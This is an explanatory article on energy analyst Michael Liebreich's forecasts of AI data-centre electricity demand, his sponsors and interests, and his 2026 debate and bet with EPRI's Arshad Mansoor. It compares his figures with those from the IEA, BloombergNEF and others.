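# Michael Liebreich on AI electricity demand and whether energy limits AI scaling

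## Who is Michael Liebreich, and what has he said about AI and electricity?

Michael Liebreich is a British energy analyst and investor. He founded New Energy Finance, a clean energy data firm now owned by Bloomberg, and hosts Cleaning Up, a podcast on climate and energy. In December 2024 he published *Generative AI – The Power and the Glory*, a long essay on how much electricity artificial intelligence would need and where it would come from. He expected demand to grow a great deal, but much less than most forecasters predicted at the time, and he was still defending his number in August 2026. Whether he is right matters to power companies and governments because they must plan lines and power stations years before data centres (the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models) are switched on, and planning for too many or too few costs money.

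### Career

Michael Liebreich writes, speaks and advises through the firm Liebreich Associates. By its account, he studied engineering at Cambridge and business at Harvard, spent the first half of the 1990s at the consultancy McKinsey, and then helped to build more than 25 companies. He founded New Energy Finance in 2004. Roberts, an American journalist who interviewed him in 2024 for *The energy transition's 5 supervillains and 5 superheroes*, traces the firm to Liebreich's realization in the early 2000s that alternative energy was becoming a real business and hardly anyone in finance took it seriously. Bloomberg (2009) announced that it had bought the company on 10 December 2009, by which time its analysts covered renewables, carbon markets, energy efficiency, biofuels, carbon capture and nuclear power. Liebreich told a committee of the US House of Representatives in September 2010 that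 he had built a team of 140 before the sale (*The Global Clean Energy Race*, 2010).

He stayed on as chief executive until 2014 and chaired the advisory board until 2017. He has been a "Senior Contributor" since the start of 2018, according to *Michael Liebreich*, a profile from Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). In that role he writes a regular column under his own name. The firm, now called BloombergNEF, publishes its own forecasts, but the estimate of AI demand in the essay is Liebreich's.

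He started Cleaning Up in July 2020, and Bryony Worthington, a member of the House of Lords, joined him as co-host. In March 2021 he set up EcoPragma Capital with Henry Lawson, another Cambridge engineer. CSaP describes EcoPragma as an investor in growing clean-energy companies, while his 2024 biography describes it as an advisory business that hopes to raise a fund. He told Roberts that he is a member of Britain's Conservative Party and considers himself centre-right, which he knows is unusual among people who work on clean energy.

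### Commercial ties

Eighteen organisations, including EcoPragma, sponsor the podcast as members of its "Leadership Circle". Cleaning Up says the benefits of membership include a yearly appearance on the show for a chief executive or other senior executive, a seat on an "Editorial Council", and promotion of the member's news.

Several of the sponsors have a financial interest in data centres. KKR, a private-equity firm, agreed in 2024 with another investor, Energy Capital Partners, to invest up to $50 billion in AI data centres. Liebreich cites the deal in his essay, and the credits of the audio version a month later list KKR among the podcast's founding sponsors. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, employs a "Chief Advocate for Data Centre and AI", whom Data Centre Magazine (2026) interviewed. Copenhagen Infrastructure Partners, a renewable-energy investor, has begun building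 a data centre at Esbjerg in Denmark with the property group Thylander, as the podcast's newsletter, Cleaning Up, reported in August 2026. National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, took part in a trial of data centres that adjust their demand to suit the grid. Wärtsilä and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make gas-fired generating equipment, the kind some data-centre developers now want for their own sites.

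Executives from these companies discuss AI demand on the show. Cleaning Up's *Michael Liebreich* page lists an October 2025 episode with the outgoing head of National Grid on how AI data centres would affect electricity use. It also lists a February 2026 episode with the head of the Portuguese utility EDP on why rising American demand could make renewables one of the decade's best investments.

Liebreich also has interests of his own. He has advised SDCL, an energy-efficiency investor and another of the sponsors, since 2019, and InnoEnergy's *Michael Liebreich*, a more recent profile, still lists that role. His angel investments have included ChargePoint, which makes electric car chargers, and Become Energy, which develops grid batteries. He told Roberts that he had invested in XLinks, a plan to bring solar and wind power from Morocco to Britain by cable. In July 2020 he became chair of the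 advisory board of Eavor, a closed-loop geothermal company, and his biography still listed the post in 2024. The AI essay describes closed-loop geothermal as "highly attractive" for data centres. It doesn't name Eavor, and its author note lists only his roles at New Energy Finance and BloombergNEF. His website does refer readers to a Register of Interests.

Companies that build, equip or finance data centres gain from high forecasts of demand, and Liebreich's forecast is low, so there is little sign that his sponsors influenced it. The conflict of interest is more serious for his advice on supply, which is closer to what they sell, although he held similar views long before the podcast had sponsors. He recommends renewables and batteries with a little gas, tied to a strong grid, and the Leadership Circle includes wind and solar developers, a maker of gas engines and the owner of a grid.

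### Units and terms

Much of the argument over AI and electricity uses two units that are easy to confuse. Gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which electricity flows, while terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy, the total that flows over a period. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data centre that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, according to Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026). Dividing by 8.76 converts these figures to an average draw of about 55 GW in 2025 and about 108 GW in 2030. The whole of the UK draws about 40 GW on average, a figure from Cleaning Up's *AI Has An Electricity Problem*, the August 2026 episode in which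 Liebreich debated Arshad Mansoor, head of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works mainly with power companies.

A data centre's installed capacity is the most power it can draw. Its average draw is lower, because the chips are not all busy all the time and operators keep some capacity spare. A 1 GW site that averages 70% of its capacity uses about 6.1 TWh a year, instead of the 8.76 TWh it would use at full capacity. Cooling and other equipment also use power, so even the best data centres draw about 1.1 watts for each watt that reaches the computers. Forecasters, including Liebreich, do not always make clear which of these quantities they mean. He presents his estimate for 2030 as additional "capacity" in one part of the essay and as 45 GW of additional "demand" in another. At full capacity, 45 GW would use 394 TWh a year, and at 70% it would use 276 TWh.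 The difference is about a third of Britain's annual electricity consumption.

AI uses electricity both to train a model and to run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. During training, tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) have to exchange data with almost no delay, so a developer wants them all on one site with a very large power supply. The site can be far from any city. Inference can run in smaller centres, which Liebreich says stay in or near towns because users do not like to wait. At the end of 2024 he put the average data centre at under 10 megawatts (a megawatt is a thousandth of a gigawatt) and the typical AI training centre at 75 to 150 megawatts. He wrote that the industry really wanted 1 to 2 gigawatts on a single site.

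The companies that want them are mostly hyperscalers, the few firms that run very large data centres. Everyone counts Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as hyperscalers, but Liebreich has said there could be anywhere from five to eight, depending on the definition.

Liebreich often converts a forecast of energy into the dispatchable power needed to cover it. Dispatchable power is generation that an operator can turn on when needed, such as a gas plant or a hydroelectric dam. Wind and solar farms depend on the weather, so they need batteries or other backup to do the same job. The top of the IEA's range in 2024 was an extra 390 TWh a year by 2030, which he translated as less than 50 GW of plant. Spread evenly over a year, 390 TWh is about 45 GW, so his figure leaves only a little margin for plants that stop for repairs.

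Finally, neither Liebreich nor Mansoor treats the grid connection queue as a forecast, but they disagree about how much of it will turn into real data centres. A developer who wants grid power for a new site applies to the grid operator and waits. Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield report in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* that the wait for a data centre can now exceed five years in the US and Europe. Where an application costs little, developers can lengthen the queue by filing for sites they may never build on. Liebreich's favourite example is Texas, with 410 GW of requests on a 77 GW grid. The UK queue stands at 50 GW, more than the country's average demand. Mansoor suggests that requiring a $5 million deposit from anyone who wants 500 megawatts would eliminate many of the requests.

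### The 2024 essay

BloombergNEF (2025) dates the essay to 24 December 2024 in its list of publications. Liebreich opens with a short history of AI and of earlier alarms over computers and electricity, including a 1999 prediction that the internet would take half the US grid within a decade. He then sets himself six questions:

1. How fast will demand for AI services grow?
2. What will AI data centres look like, and where will they be?
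3. How many of them will companies build?
4. Which will win, Koomey's Law (for decades, the computing done per unit of energy doubled about every 18 months) or the Jevons effect (when efficiency makes something cheaper to use, people use more of it)?
5. Which sources of power will meet the demand?
6. What will AI do to the wider economy?

Liebreich concludes that US data-centre capacity will somewhat more than double by 2030, adding about 30 GW, and that the rest of the world will add no more than 15 GW. He expects technology companies to find, after some expensive experiments, that the best way to power all this is to build whatever generation is cheapest for everybody else, connect it to a sound grid and maintain good relations with local communities.

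People outside the energy business also read the essay. Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog on AI tools, recommended it on 12 January 2025. Willison (2025) called it "epic" and said he had learned a great deal from it. He repeated many of its figures without checking them, including the 45 GW and some striking efficiency claims from the chipmaker Nvidia. He was a little less sure whether this wave of demand would differ from earlier ones ("Maybe") and found the ending "somewhat optimistic".

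Substantial published criticism of the essay is hard to find, but that counts for little in its favour. Willison writes about software, not grids, and the forecasters whose numbers Liebreich thought too high may have seen no need to answer a column. One who did respond in person was Mansoor, the president of EPRI, whose forecast Liebreich had put higher than his own. Mansoor had already argued against Liebreich at a European electricity conference, and in 2026 he came on the podcast and told Liebreich to change his number.

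### His statements on AI, in order

The podcast episodes here are the ones that deal most directly with AI and power.

- 2021: a white paper proposing "green giants", very large data centres outside cities that run on clean power and help the grid. Liebreich looks back on it in the 2024 essay.
- 27 November 2024: an interview for Cleaning Up with the technology writer Azeem Azhar, on AI and energy.
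- 24 December 2024: "Generative AI – The Power and the Glory".
- 22 January 2025: the audio version of the essay, Cleaning Up's *Audioblog 14*.
- 1 March 2025: "AI data centre power and glory – an update", in Liebreich's own newsletter. He introduced it by noting that the essay predated the "big reveal" from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained model had just unsettled investors.
- 26 November 2025: *Inside Europe's Largest AI Data Centre*, recorded at Sines in Portugal, where the developer Start Campus is building a 1.2 GW site.
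- 19 March 2026: *Can We Stop Data Centres Breaking The Grid?*, with Varun Sivaram and Steve Smith, on the trial that the start-up Emerald AI ran with National Grid and Nvidia.
- 20 May 2026: *Can Anyone Catch China's Clean Tech Lead?*, a conversation with Worthington that takes in whether nuclear power can support AI.
- 29 July 2026: *The Crisis Forcing An Energy Revolution*, with Jonathan Maxwell, the head of SDCL, which touches on power for data centres.
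- 12 August 2026: *AI Has An Electricity Problem*, the debate with Mansoor.

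## Why does he distrust the largest forecasts?

Liebreich thought the IEA's forecasts in 2024 were too low, so he disputes only the highest forecasts. He argues that alarms about computers' electricity use have proved false before, that developers ask for far more grid connections than they will ever use, and that the energy needed for a given amount of computing keeps falling. The argument about grid connections has held up best. The argument from history has held up poorly, and greater efficiency may increase electricity demand rather than reduce it.

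### Past scares

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the digital economy could reasonably use half of the US grid's electricity within a decade. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that data centres had doubled their consumption between 2000 and 2006, to about 1.5% of the country's electricity, and might double it again by 2011. Liebreich says they still used less than 2% in 2011.

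He credits mostly the move to cloud computing. Companies that had run their own servers began renting computing from firms with large, modern data centres, which had newer chips and wasted less power on cooling. Engineers measure that waste by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a data centre uses divided by the power its servers use. The average fell from 2.7 in 2007 to 1.5 in 2021, which means that cooling and other overheads fell from 1.7 watts to 0.5 watts for every watt of computing. That change alone cuts the electricity needed for the same computing by 44%.

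The next alarm came in 2015, when Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler of Huawei forecast that data centres could use up to 1,700 TWh a year by 2022. The IEA later estimated that they used 240 to 340 TWh in 2022, between a seventh and a fifth of that forecast. David Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* includes the IEA estimate in a table of credible figures. In 2017, the World Economic Forum and Newsweek warned that cryptocurrency mining could consume all the world's electricity by 2020. Instead, miners bought more efficient machines, regulators intervened, the currency Ethereum stopped using an energy-intensive method to verify transactions, and prices crashed.

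Amory Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, tells much the same story and adds what the mistake cost. Lovins, an American physicist known for his work on energy efficiency, blames a coal-industry campaign for the claim about half the grid, and gives its target date as 2020, where Liebreich has Huber and Mills expecting it within ten years. Between 1997 and 2003 American power companies ordered more than 225 GW of new plant, partly because they believed such forecasts, and demand took a decade or two to catch up. He also cites a review of forecasts that US utilities made between 2006 and 2023. Looking five years ahead, they overestimated total demand by 8% on average. Data centres used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, so the ordinary error in a utility's forecast was larger than the whole industry. (Lovins cites Liebreich's essay, so he is not a fully independent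 witness.)

The forecasts about data centres failed because efficiency rose almost as fast as the use of computers. Lovins estimates that computing services grew by 550% up to 2018 while data centres' electricity use grew by 6%. Mytton's table shows the same plateau, with worldwide use rising from 193 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018. The plateau ended soon afterwards. American data centres used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, an increase of about 18% a year. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and AI-focused sites used 50% more. Global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's press release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. At 17% a year, data centres' consumption doubles in about four and a half years, compared with about ninety at the 2010–2018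 pace.

Liebreich conceded part of this in the essay. He wrote that demand had finally begun to rise rapidly in 2020, as the move to the cloud slowed and GPUs drawing up to 700 watts began to replace ordinary processors that drew 100 to 200. The savings on cooling have mostly run out too. Lovins's figures imply an average PUE of about 1.56 in 2024, no better than Liebreich's figure for 2021, and the ratio cannot go below 1. Cutting every data centre's PUE from 1.5 to 1.1, the level of the best sites, would offset two years of growth at the 2025 rate.

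The history is still useful against the most extreme claims. If data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, as Lovins says, then their 17% growth in 2025 raised world demand by roughly a quarter of a percent, about a twelfth of that year's total growth. They remain far from using half the grid. That growth was also in line with the IEA's projection, so it doesn't vindicate the more aggressive forecasters.

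But forecasters have also underestimated demand. Liebreich opens his essay by noting that the IEA's 2023 electricity market report didn't mention data centres. Looking only at the forecasts that were too high would bias a reader towards expecting the next one to be too high.

Mansoor thinks the comparison with the internet is wrong in principle. When Liebreich warned the European electricity conference about another "moral panic", Mansoor answered that engineers were now building an artificial brain, and that nobody could grasp how much electricity it would need. Two years into the boom, he argued that AI will take 10 to 15 years to build out, compared with 40 to 60 for railways and electricity grids. He accepts that a stock-market correction will come, but expects the demand to survive it. The growth since 2023 gives some support to his view about speed, though Liebreich reminded him that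 a few years of fast growth also preceded the dot-com crash.

### Requests for grid connections

Liebreich complains that people treat the 410 GW of requests in Texas, which has a 77 GW grid, as demand that will arrive. He told Mansoor on Cleaning Up that 10 to 40 GW was more likely. Mansoor, whose own forecast is high, expects about 5 GW of the 50 GW in the British queue. So each man discounts a queue by about 90% or more.

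Lovins also gives earlier figures for Texas, where the grid operator's queue of requests grew from 41 GW in early 2024 to 99 GW a year later. Data centres accounted for only 41 GW of the 99. Much of the rest came from cryptocurrency miners, hydrogen producers and industrial companies.

A company choosing between sites may inflate the numbers by applying for a grid connection at all of them. Landowners also apply, hoping to sell a plot and its place in the queue to a data-centre firm. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, said in March 2025 that technology customers had made the same request to five or six utilities the year before, according to The Star's *Energy bosses shrug off DeepSeek to focus on powering AI boom* (2025). He thought the frenzy had eased a little since.

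Duplicates alone wouldn't bring the Texas figure down to Liebreich's range. If every real project appeared five times, 410 GW would shrink to 82 GW, still twice his upper figure, so most of the real projects would also have to fail or shrink. Some shrinkage is normal because, according to the IEA, operators often ask for a larger connection than they need at first, then add servers gradually. Lovins quotes a former Microsoft energy executive who estimated that AEP, a large US utility, had received 80 to 90 GW of requests, of which about 15 GW was real. That is roughly one-sixth, a smaller cut than Liebreich makes.

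He compares the demand for grid connections to the hoarding he saw in the 2000s, when solar manufacturers ran short of refined silicon. Stock-market analysts, who he thinks knew very little about the business, asked every company that wanted to list its shares whether it had secured a supply. Companies signed contracts at $400 to $500 a kilogram, although silicon had previously cost $20 and soon fell back to that price. He says each company acted rationally, but the combined result was irrational. A grid connection now makes a data-centre developer's business plan look credible to investors, as a silicon contract did for a solar firm.

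The comparison works well for the queue. It gives less reason to doubt demand, because firms can hoard a scarce input whether or not they have a real market, and the solar industry went on to grow enormously. By Liebreich's own figure, wind and solar made up 91% of the generating capacity added worldwide in 2023.

Mansoor's remedy, the deposit, is already used in the US. He said developers there put down $2 million to $5 million for 500 MW, which has thinned the queue a great deal, while Britain is only starting. Liebreich said a data centre of that size would cost $30 billion, and Mansoor argued that a serious developer could therefore easily afford $5 million. Liebreich replied that a speculator could too, if a longer list of projects helped to sell part of the company for billions.

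The arithmetic supports Liebreich. At $5 million for each 500 MW, developers could hold every place in the Texas queue for $4.1 billion, about a seventh of the cost of one 500 MW data centre. A deposit that small may drive out landowners without financial backing, but it probably won't deter a company preparing to go public.

Liebreich and Mansoor agree that the queue isn't the same as demand, but they disagree about what to look at instead. Mansoor reads the order books of the companies that make gas turbines, transformers and solar equipment, and says he doesn't much care whether the queue is 50 GW or 500 GW. Liebreich thinks the number matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to build pylons. Order books are better evidence than queues because ordering a turbine costs real money, and the IEA reports that turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. But orders show what buyers expect, and buyers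 can all be wrong at once. The power companies that overbuilt around 2000 had ordered their turbines too.

This argument also applies to only some of the forecasts Liebreich dislikes. One is the Texas grid operator's, which was built from requests and predicted that peak demand would rise from a record 85.5 GW in 2023 to 148 GW in 2030. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm with one of the highest forecasts of 2024, started instead from the number of AI chips that Nvidia expected to sell, so the argument doesn't apply to its forecast. Liebreich has other reasons to doubt that one. Customers may not pay enough for AI to justify the chips, and builders may run short of transformers, permits or electricians. He adds that even if all the chips arrive, they could need much less power for the same work.

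### Efficiency, rebound and DeepSeek

If computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, as Koomey's Law holds, it rises about 40-fold in eight years. Nvidia claims a 45,000-fold improvement over eight years in the energy used per token, the small unit of data that an AI model processes. That is nearly a fourfold gain every year. Lovins uses about the same rate, but warns that such comparisons depend heavily on their assumptions. He calculates that one generation of Nvidia chips is 31 times more efficient than an older one, while another expert he cites reads the data as showing a gain of up to 750-fold.

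Liebreich thinks the efficiency gains can continue because a GPU is a whole system of many processors, memory, switches and controllers. Engineers can improve each part, how the parts work together, and the software that runs on them. Koomey derived his law from central processors, which do one calculation at a time and will eventually reach a physical limit, though not for decades. When an American supercomputing centre ran four scientific programs on both kinds of chip, the GPUs used a fifth of the energy on average.

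His clearest example comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Training a model with 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) required 15 MW with Nvidia's Hopper chips but only 4 MW with their successors, Blackwell, even though each Blackwell chip draws 70% more power. If both runs last equally long, the developer saves 11 MW. But if it uses the original 15 MW to do 3.75 times as many runs, it saves no power.

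Liebreich says research in most fields finds that extra use offsets only a quarter to a third of an efficiency gain. In Huang's example, that would mean 1.7 to 1.9 runs for every one before, using a total of about 7 or 8 MW, half of what the old chips needed. He allows that AI may be an exception, because a dramatic fall in costs could speed up both AI adoption and economic growth. He hopes it will, "for the sake of human progress".

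So far AI does look like an exception. Developers were putting better chips into larger clusters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs and GPT-4 on 25,000, and by the end of 2024 Elon Musk's xAI had a site with 100,000. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the tasks had stayed the same, these sites would have done about fifteen times as much work as the year before.

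Cheaper computing isn't the only reason for the growth. The main AI providers reported that their active users tripled in a year, and many of the new users would have come anyway as the models improved. The size of the true rebound is therefore unknown, but the figures rule out the case in which efficiency holds total consumption flat, as it did in the 2010s.

The argument was tested publicly within weeks of the essay, when DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that it could match leading models with much less computing. Lovins writes that, by some accounts, its methods could cut the energy for training by 90 to 95%, though he adds that running the model might matter more and use more energy. A Morningstar strategist quoted in Energy Daily saw a threat to power generators and thought that "market expectations went too far". By contrast, Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* (2025)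 reported that Morgan Stanley's energy analysts expected cheaper AI to lead people to use more of it.

Investors soon came to share Morgan Stanley's view. Nvidia's shares recovered most of their losses, and in July it became the first company worth $4 trillion, according to Brookings' *Why AI demand for energy will continue to increase*. Bloomberg Intelligence had by then forecast that AI's energy demand could grow as much as fourfold by 2032, even with gains like DeepSeek's. Liebreich updated his essay in March 2025, after DeepSeek's debut, and has not lowered his estimate since. In his 2026 debate with Mansoor, he gave the same figure for the US, 30 GW by 2030.

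One number in the essay is already out of date. Liebreich cited an estimate from EPRI that a ChatGPT query used 2.9 watt-hours, against 0.3 for a Google search, and concluded that even the data centres that answer queries would need 100 MW or more. The IEA now says that a simple text query typically uses less electricity than a television does over the same time. A 100-watt television uses about 0.3 watt-hours in ten seconds, so a ten-second answer would use at most about a tenth of the essay's figure. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of the electricity data centres use.

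That helps Liebreich's case only for simple questions. Generating video, or having an AI agent work through a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. A request that takes a thousand times 0.3 watt-hours uses about a hundred times what the essay assumed.

In the essay, he also goes straight from Nvidia's efficiency claims to his best estimate for 2030 without showing how much he deducted for efficiency or added back for rebound. A point he later made in the debate weakens the case for any deduction. He said data centres won't slow down their computers to help the grid, because the owner of a $60 billion, 1 GW site always has another task waiting to run. If chips did four times as much work per watt, that owner would run four times as much work and still draw the full gigawatt. Efficiency would then increase the AI each gigawatt can deliver,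 but total power demand would depend on how quickly companies can build and pay for data centres.

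## How much data-centre capacity does he expect, and will electricity limit AI?

Liebreich expects American data centres to add about 30 GW between the end of 2024 and 2030, and the rest of the world to add 15 GW at most. Most major forecasts are now higher. His American figure may still turn out about right, depending on what one counts, but his figure for the rest of the world already looks too low. He thinks shortages of power, equipment and electricians will slow the build-out, but his biggest doubt is whether investors will keep paying for it.

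### The 2024 estimate

In the essay, Liebreich compared forecasts by the IEA, EPRI and SemiAnalysis with those of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US regulator, and two consultancies, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and McKinsey. They used different units and starting years, so the comparison is loose. These were the forecasts for 2030 as they stood in late 2024:

| Forecaster | World | United States |
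|---|---|---|
| IEA | 120 to 390 TWh a year more | – |
| FERC | – | From 21 GW to 35 GW |
| BCG | – | 7.5% of electricity, up from 2.5% in 2022 |
| EPRI | – | Up to 9.1% of electricity |
| McKinsey | 240 GW more than in 2023 | Up to 12% of electricity |
| SemiAnalysis | Triples to about 1,500 TWh a year | Nearly 15% of electricity |
| Liebreich | At most 45 GW more | About 30 GW more |

(The essay has FERC "adding" 21 to 35 GW, but it also gives the increase as no more than two-thirds, which fits a rise from 21 to 35.)

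Liebreich placed his 30 GW forecast somewhat above those of the IEA and FERC, below those of BCG, EPRI and McKinsey, and well below SemiAnalysis's. He found the lowest forecasts hard to justify because developers were buying more chips and each chip was using more power. Nvidia's leading model drew up to 400 watts in 2020, and the one due at the end of 2024 would draw up to 1,200. His 30 GW figure is a judgement, and the essay gives no calculation for it.

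Whether Liebreich's forecast is higher or lower than BCG's depends on what he meant by a gigawatt. BCG's extra five percentage points come to about 200 TWh a year at 2023 levels of American consumption, or an average draw of 23 GW. Liebreich's 30 GW is above that if he meant average draw, but slightly below it if he meant capacity running at 70%, which would average 21 GW.

He expected two-thirds of the growth to be in the US, largely for reasons he took from SemiAnalysis. Europe had only 4% of the world's AI computing capacity, and its businesses paid about twice the American price for power. China couldn't buy Nvidia's latest chips. The Gulf states had money and ambition but very little experience.

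### Later forecasts

Liebreich's 45 GW would use at most 394 TWh a year. In April 2025 the IEA's base case had data centre consumption rising by 530 TWh, from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. Within four months of his forecast, the agency he had thought too cautious was predicting more than he was. Its 2026 update raised the 2030 figure only slightly, to 950 TWh, and by November its forecast under current policies was roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026).

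The first year of results also suggests that his forecast is too low. Data centres used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. If they added the same amount every year, the increase from 2024 to 2030 would be 420 TWh, which is above his maximum. The IEA, which tracks construction by satellite, reports that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months.

The problem is mostly outside the US. The IEA's 2026 projection implies about 61 GW of extra average draw worldwide between 2024 and 2030. If the US accounts for 30 GW of that, the rest of the world accounts for about 31 GW, twice Liebreich's limit.

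BloombergNEF, the firm he founded, now publishes much higher numbers. Its *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), released in November, projects that data centres will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7% of the world's electricity. Liebreich's forecast is for 2030, so the two don't directly contradict each other. If demand kept growing at 17% a year, its 2025 rate, the IEA's figure of 485 TWh would reach about 2,330 TWh in ten years.

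The US figures can be compared more directly. *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW by 2033* (Walton, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF's chip-based model projects about 118 GW of US demand by 2030. Liebreich wrote that adding his 30 GW would somewhat more than double US capacity, which implies a total of under 60 GW. The model's projection is therefore at least twice his.

These forecasts change quickly. In July 2026 BloombergNEF also predicted 194 GW of American demand by 2035, 83% more than it had forecast the previous December (TechSpot, *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035*, 2026). A forecast that changes this much in seven months is a poor basis for planning a grid. Some forecasters doubt their own results. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, expected data centres to add roughly 90 GW to America's peak demand by 2030, but its own John Wilson told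 Latitude Media (2025) that "the data center number is too high". The IEA says bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, although it sees more room for growth after 2030.

### The bet with Mansoor

When Mansoor came on the podcast in August 2026, he predicted 100 GW of new American demand within five or six years, and said that EPRI's own report from six months earlier was obsolete. The US draws about 450 GW on average, so 100 GW running at full load would add more than a fifth. Liebreich brought up his own published forecast of 30 GW for 2030, and Mansoor told him to "change it." Liebreich said he wasn't sure he would, and proposed a bet.

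Liebreich has bet Mansoor dinner at the best Indian restaurant in London that the US won't have added 100 GW by 2032. He guesses the figure will be "probably 50".

They left the terms of their bet vague. Mansoor offered 100 GW of "installed capacity", Liebreich repeated it as "additional AI compute", and neither gave a starting date or said who would do the counting. Mansoor also expects computers for AI to appear in homes, warehouses and empty offices within a year, and they didn't discuss whether those would count. Later in the conversation Mansoor called "60, 80, 100 gigawatt" realistic for 2032, and the bottom of that range is close to Liebreich's forecast. If the total were 80 GW, Liebreich would win the dinner even though Mansoor's number was closer.

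Liebreich's main support came from Jigar Shah, who ran the US Energy Department's loan office under President Biden. Shah had worked through the things a data centre needs: a grid connection, transformers and other electrical equipment, AI chips, high-bandwidth memory, and enough plumbers and electricians. Even assuming that every one of these supplies grew very quickly, he got only 34 GW by 2030. Liebreich said on Cleaning Up that the US added 2.5 GW of AI computing in 2025, and that Shah projected another 3 GW in 2026, 5 GW in 2027 and 7 GW in 2028. With 9 GW in 2029 and 10 GW in 2030, the total for 2026 to 2030 is 34 GW.

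Liebreich told Mansoor that reaching 100 GW by the end of 2032 would take another 66 GW in two years. Annual construction would have to jump from 10 GW to more than 30 GW, which he called an "improbable step change". Mansoor replied that regulations and markets were changing in ways he hadn't seen in 30 years in the US, and that he wouldn't call anything impossible. Liebreich said such talk made him nostalgic for the dot-com bubble.

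The jump comes from attaching Mansoor's total to Shah's path, which Mansoor never accepted. If annual additions started at the same 2.5 GW in 2025 and grew by 45% a year, they would also total 100 GW by the end of 2032, with no sudden step. That growth would still be very steep, requiring the country to build about 34 GW in 2032 alone, but it would be slower than the recent growth the IEA has observed by satellite.

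Much therefore depends on the 2.5 GW figure. Liebreich's essay cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the AI chips due to ship worldwide in 2024 would need up to 4.2 GW. If two-thirds of them went to the US, they would need up to 2.8 GW there, a year earlier. Data centres' share of American electricity rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 5.9% by mid-2026, according to estimates from two different organisations. On a total of 4,000 TWh, this is about 7 GW of extra average draw in about three years, or a little over 3 GW of new capacity a year at 70% use. So 2.5 GW is believable for AI alone, but probably at the low end. It would be lower than other counts if it leaves out cooling or buildings that don't have their chips yet.

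A bigger problem with using Shah as support is that Liebreich's 30 GW covered all data centres, including those that store email and run company software. If 34 GW of AI computing arrives by 2030, the total for all data centres will probably be higher still, and his 30 GW will have been too low. On Shah's path, though, the US will have added only 5.5 GW by the end of 2026, two years into the six Liebreich allowed. That does not show that his forecast was wrong. Reaching 30 GW would take a little over 6 GW a year from then on.

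Liebreich had used Shah's numbers before, in Cleaning Up's *Can Anyone Catch China's Clean Tech Lead?* (2026), recorded that April. He told Worthington that the world would have to get used to "tens of gigawatts, not in the hundreds", and that many Californian hopes would be dashed. She wasn't convinced, because AI agents that carry out tasks on their own had spread unexpectedly in a single quarter, and she didn't think anyone could say what the next few would bring. Liebreich agreed that the technology was real, having just built a working website without knowing a line of code, but he was sceptical about how fast anyone could build the hardware.

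### Who will pay for it?

For the essay he borrowed a calculation by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In June 2024 Cahn estimated that technology companies would need $600 billion a year in AI revenue to justify what they were about to spend on Nvidia's chips, and that they could expect $100 billion at most in the near term. Liebreich divided the $600 billion among possible customers. A billion well-connected people would have to pay $600 each, directly or through other products, which is about what a mobile phone costs them. If only the 100 million heaviest users paid, they or their employers would have to pay $6,000 each. He thought both were possible, but that budgets could take a decade to catch up.

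Liebreich put this to the technology writer Azeem Azhar in Cleaning Up's *Can Exponential Growth Save a Finite Planet?* (2024). Azhar answered that customers were already paying, unlike in the dot-com years, and that companies selling AI to businesses were reaching their first revenue milestones three times as fast as the best cloud software firms had. He still thought a correction was bound to come, but that its type was uncertain. He said some shares took 70 years to recover after the British railway boom of the 1840s.

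Spending has grown since then. Azhar quoted a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $280 billion for worldwide spending on data centres and their chips in 2024. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies alone spent over $400 billion in 2025 and were on course to spend 75% more in 2026, or over $700 billion. These figures measure different things, but if the revenue needed has risen in proportion to spending, it is now around $1.5 trillion, or $1,500 each from a billion people.

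Revenue has risen faster than spending. The main AI providers reported five times as much revenue as a year earlier and three times as many users, so revenue per user rose by about two-thirds. This counts against Liebreich's expectation that budgets would be slow to appear. But revenue started from a much smaller base than spending, so the gap in dollars may still have widened.

Liebreich's best argument against Mansoor is financial, though he didn't quite make it. He told Mansoor that the hyperscalers were betting about $2 trillion, roughly their whole balance sheet, even if it looked modest beside their stock-market value of $15 trillion to $20 trillion. At Liebreich's own price of $60 billion per gigawatt, $2 trillion buys 33 GW, while Mansoor's 100 GW would cost $6 trillion. The companies would have to earn or borrow the other $4 trillion, and the IEA already says that data-centre investment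 has outgrown what they can fund themselves.

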